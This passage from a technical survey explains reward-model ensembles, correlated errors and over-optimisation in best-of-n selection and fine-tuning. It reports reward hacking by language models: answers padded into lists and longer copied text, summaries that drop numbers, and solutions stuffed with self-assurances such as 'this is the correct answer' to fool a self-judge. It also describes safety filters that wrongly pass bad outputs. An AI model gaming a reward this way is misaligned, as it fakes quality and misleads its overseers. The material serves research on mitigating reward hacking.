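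When best-of-n selection of summaries used a single scorer, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an unselected one in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their original training, and to 90% with one whose members didn't. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although it did slightly better than the mean with smaller scorers on summaries.

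Fine-tuning with these ensembles still exploited errors that all their members shared:

- **Lists.** About half of the chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original. The longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, also doubled.
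- **Missing numbers.** When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a summary that states fewer facts has fewer to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models score borderline answers differently but can all make the same mistake about answers far from their training data. Fine-tuning moves the generative model towards such answers. Measured over-optimisation was also greater with a separate language model as the judge than with the larger reward model, probably because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble.

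Later researchers made ensembles more efficient. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several specialised parts into one reward model, notes that ensembles often need extra resources for training or use. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared model performed about as well as three separate models. Sharing a model saves computation but does not correct errors that come from the model's original training.

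Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) fine-tuned a model on school mathematics. They asked language models whether each answer was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Its solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

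Averaging the rewards from four evaluators (the model itself and three from other families) made the reward smoother but ended in the same collapse, even though averaging logarithms penalises disagreement. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.29, compared with a plain average of 0.68. The generator therefore had to find solutions that most of the evaluators would score highly.

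Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. Fine-tuning is a harsher test than selecting among a fixed set of candidates because it can build up an exploit over many updates.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

A little algebra explains why ensembles help less than their size suggests. If m scorers have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then the error of their mean has the variance

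$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)$$

With ρ = 0, four scorers cut the variance to a quarter. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of scorers would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

They also give a limit on how much selection can overstate quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average overstatement from choosing the best of n candidates is at most

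$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

where v is the variance parameter of the combined error, and any constant error for the prompt comes on top. An ensemble worth 1.5 scorers divides v by 1.5, so its limit at 64 candidates is the same as a single scorer's at 16. The gain is useful, but a larger pool of candidates soon uses it up.

As in MBR decoding, disagreement between scorers reveals only the errors they don't share. If three scorers all give a text 8 out of 10, they may all be right or all overrate it, and it is impossible to determine which from their scores alone. Penalising disagreement doesn't change the score of such a text, because the scorers agree.

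*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the result of steering by an ensemble approaches that of steering by the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided the errors are unbiased. Errors that the members share remain, and their effect grows exponentially with the reward strength λ, because an overestimate of e multiplies an output's weight in the tilted distribution by exp(λe). At λ = 10, for example, if every scorer overestimates an output by 0.3, that output gets about 20 times the weight it should, however many scorers the ensemble has.

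Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules on real answers. A small language model generated up to 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer to 12 problems, and choosing by the minimum or by the mean with a disagreement penalty gave 13. Using only the reward model that had done best on separate problems gave 9. These differences are too small to show which rule is best. At least one correct solution was available for 44 problems, so every rule chose a wrong answer for most of the problems it could have got right.

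### When the constraint makes mistakes

A threshold on a classifier's score keeps a high score on one reward from making up for a failure on another, but only if the classifier is right. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a sampler that rejects candidates the classifier scores below a threshold and returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward. Bad candidates that the classifier wrongly passes stay eligible, and the reward determines how often the sampler returns them.

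They illustrate this with three kinds of output. Good outputs, which the classifier accepts, make up 39% of draws. Bad outputs that it wrongly accepts make up 1%, and bad outputs that it correctly rejects make up the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for good outputs and 0.2 for wrongly accepted ones. The learned reward adds random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for good outputs and 1.0 for wrongly accepted ones.

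The classifier labels about 99% of all outputs correctly, and with a single draw only about 2% of the outputs that pass are bad. But the bad outputs' scores are so spread out that bad outputs dominate the top of the ranking. Above a score of 1.5, they outnumber the good ones by about eleven to one. With 8,192 candidates, the sampler returns a bad output 99.96% of the time. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass would keep the share of bad outputs near 2%.

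An experiment with a real chatbot showed that the reward can make this problem either worse or better. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts and kept the candidates and the filter the same. With one reward model, the share of selected answers that broke the rule rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. (A second classifier decided which answers broke the rule, so these figures contain its errors too.)

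With 256 candidates, only 1.6% of selections for both reward models were bad because no good answer had passed the filter. The rest of the difference came from how often a bad answer outscored the good ones, which testing the filter alone would not have shown.

A chi-squared penalty like the one in InferenceTimePessimism can limit how strongly the sampler favours any eligible output, but it can't remove bad outputs that the filter has let through. With the second reward model, the penalty led to 8.7% bad answers, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection, because the ranking was helping to keep bad answers out.

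### When adding a reward helps

A new reward's errors should differ from those of the existing one. Suppose both rewards estimate the same quality, and we average them with equal weight. If their errors are independent, the average is more accurate than the existing reward alone as long as the new reward's error variance is less than three times that of the existing one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.7 times.

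That correlation is best measured on outputs that strong selection favours, using human ratings or known answers as the standard. Eisenstein and colleagues' models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary data, but this accuracy did not predict how they would behave on unfamiliar answers. A reward based on different evidence is more promising than another model trained on similar data. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, for example, a few known answers helped more than three additional evaluators.

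The rewards also need comparable scales. One simple method is to divide each reward by its standard deviation among the base model's outputs for the same prompt, and then choose the weights. This equalises the influence of the rewards but not their reliability, so a noisy scorer may still need a lower weight. The sum also has a wider spread than its parts. If two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so λ has to fall by about 30% to keep the selection pressure similar. Another option is to average ranks, which worked well for the image ensemble of Ma and colleagues.

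Finally, some measure of quality has to stay out of the reward, because a measure stops being an independent check once it is added, as acceptability did in Wang and colleagues' combined runs. Wahi recommends keeping evidence of task quality that doesn't depend on the optimised score, and stating exactly what that evidence measures. For steered text, this evidence should include ratings from readers. It should also include a measure of variety across outputs, because all four combination rules score one text at a time.
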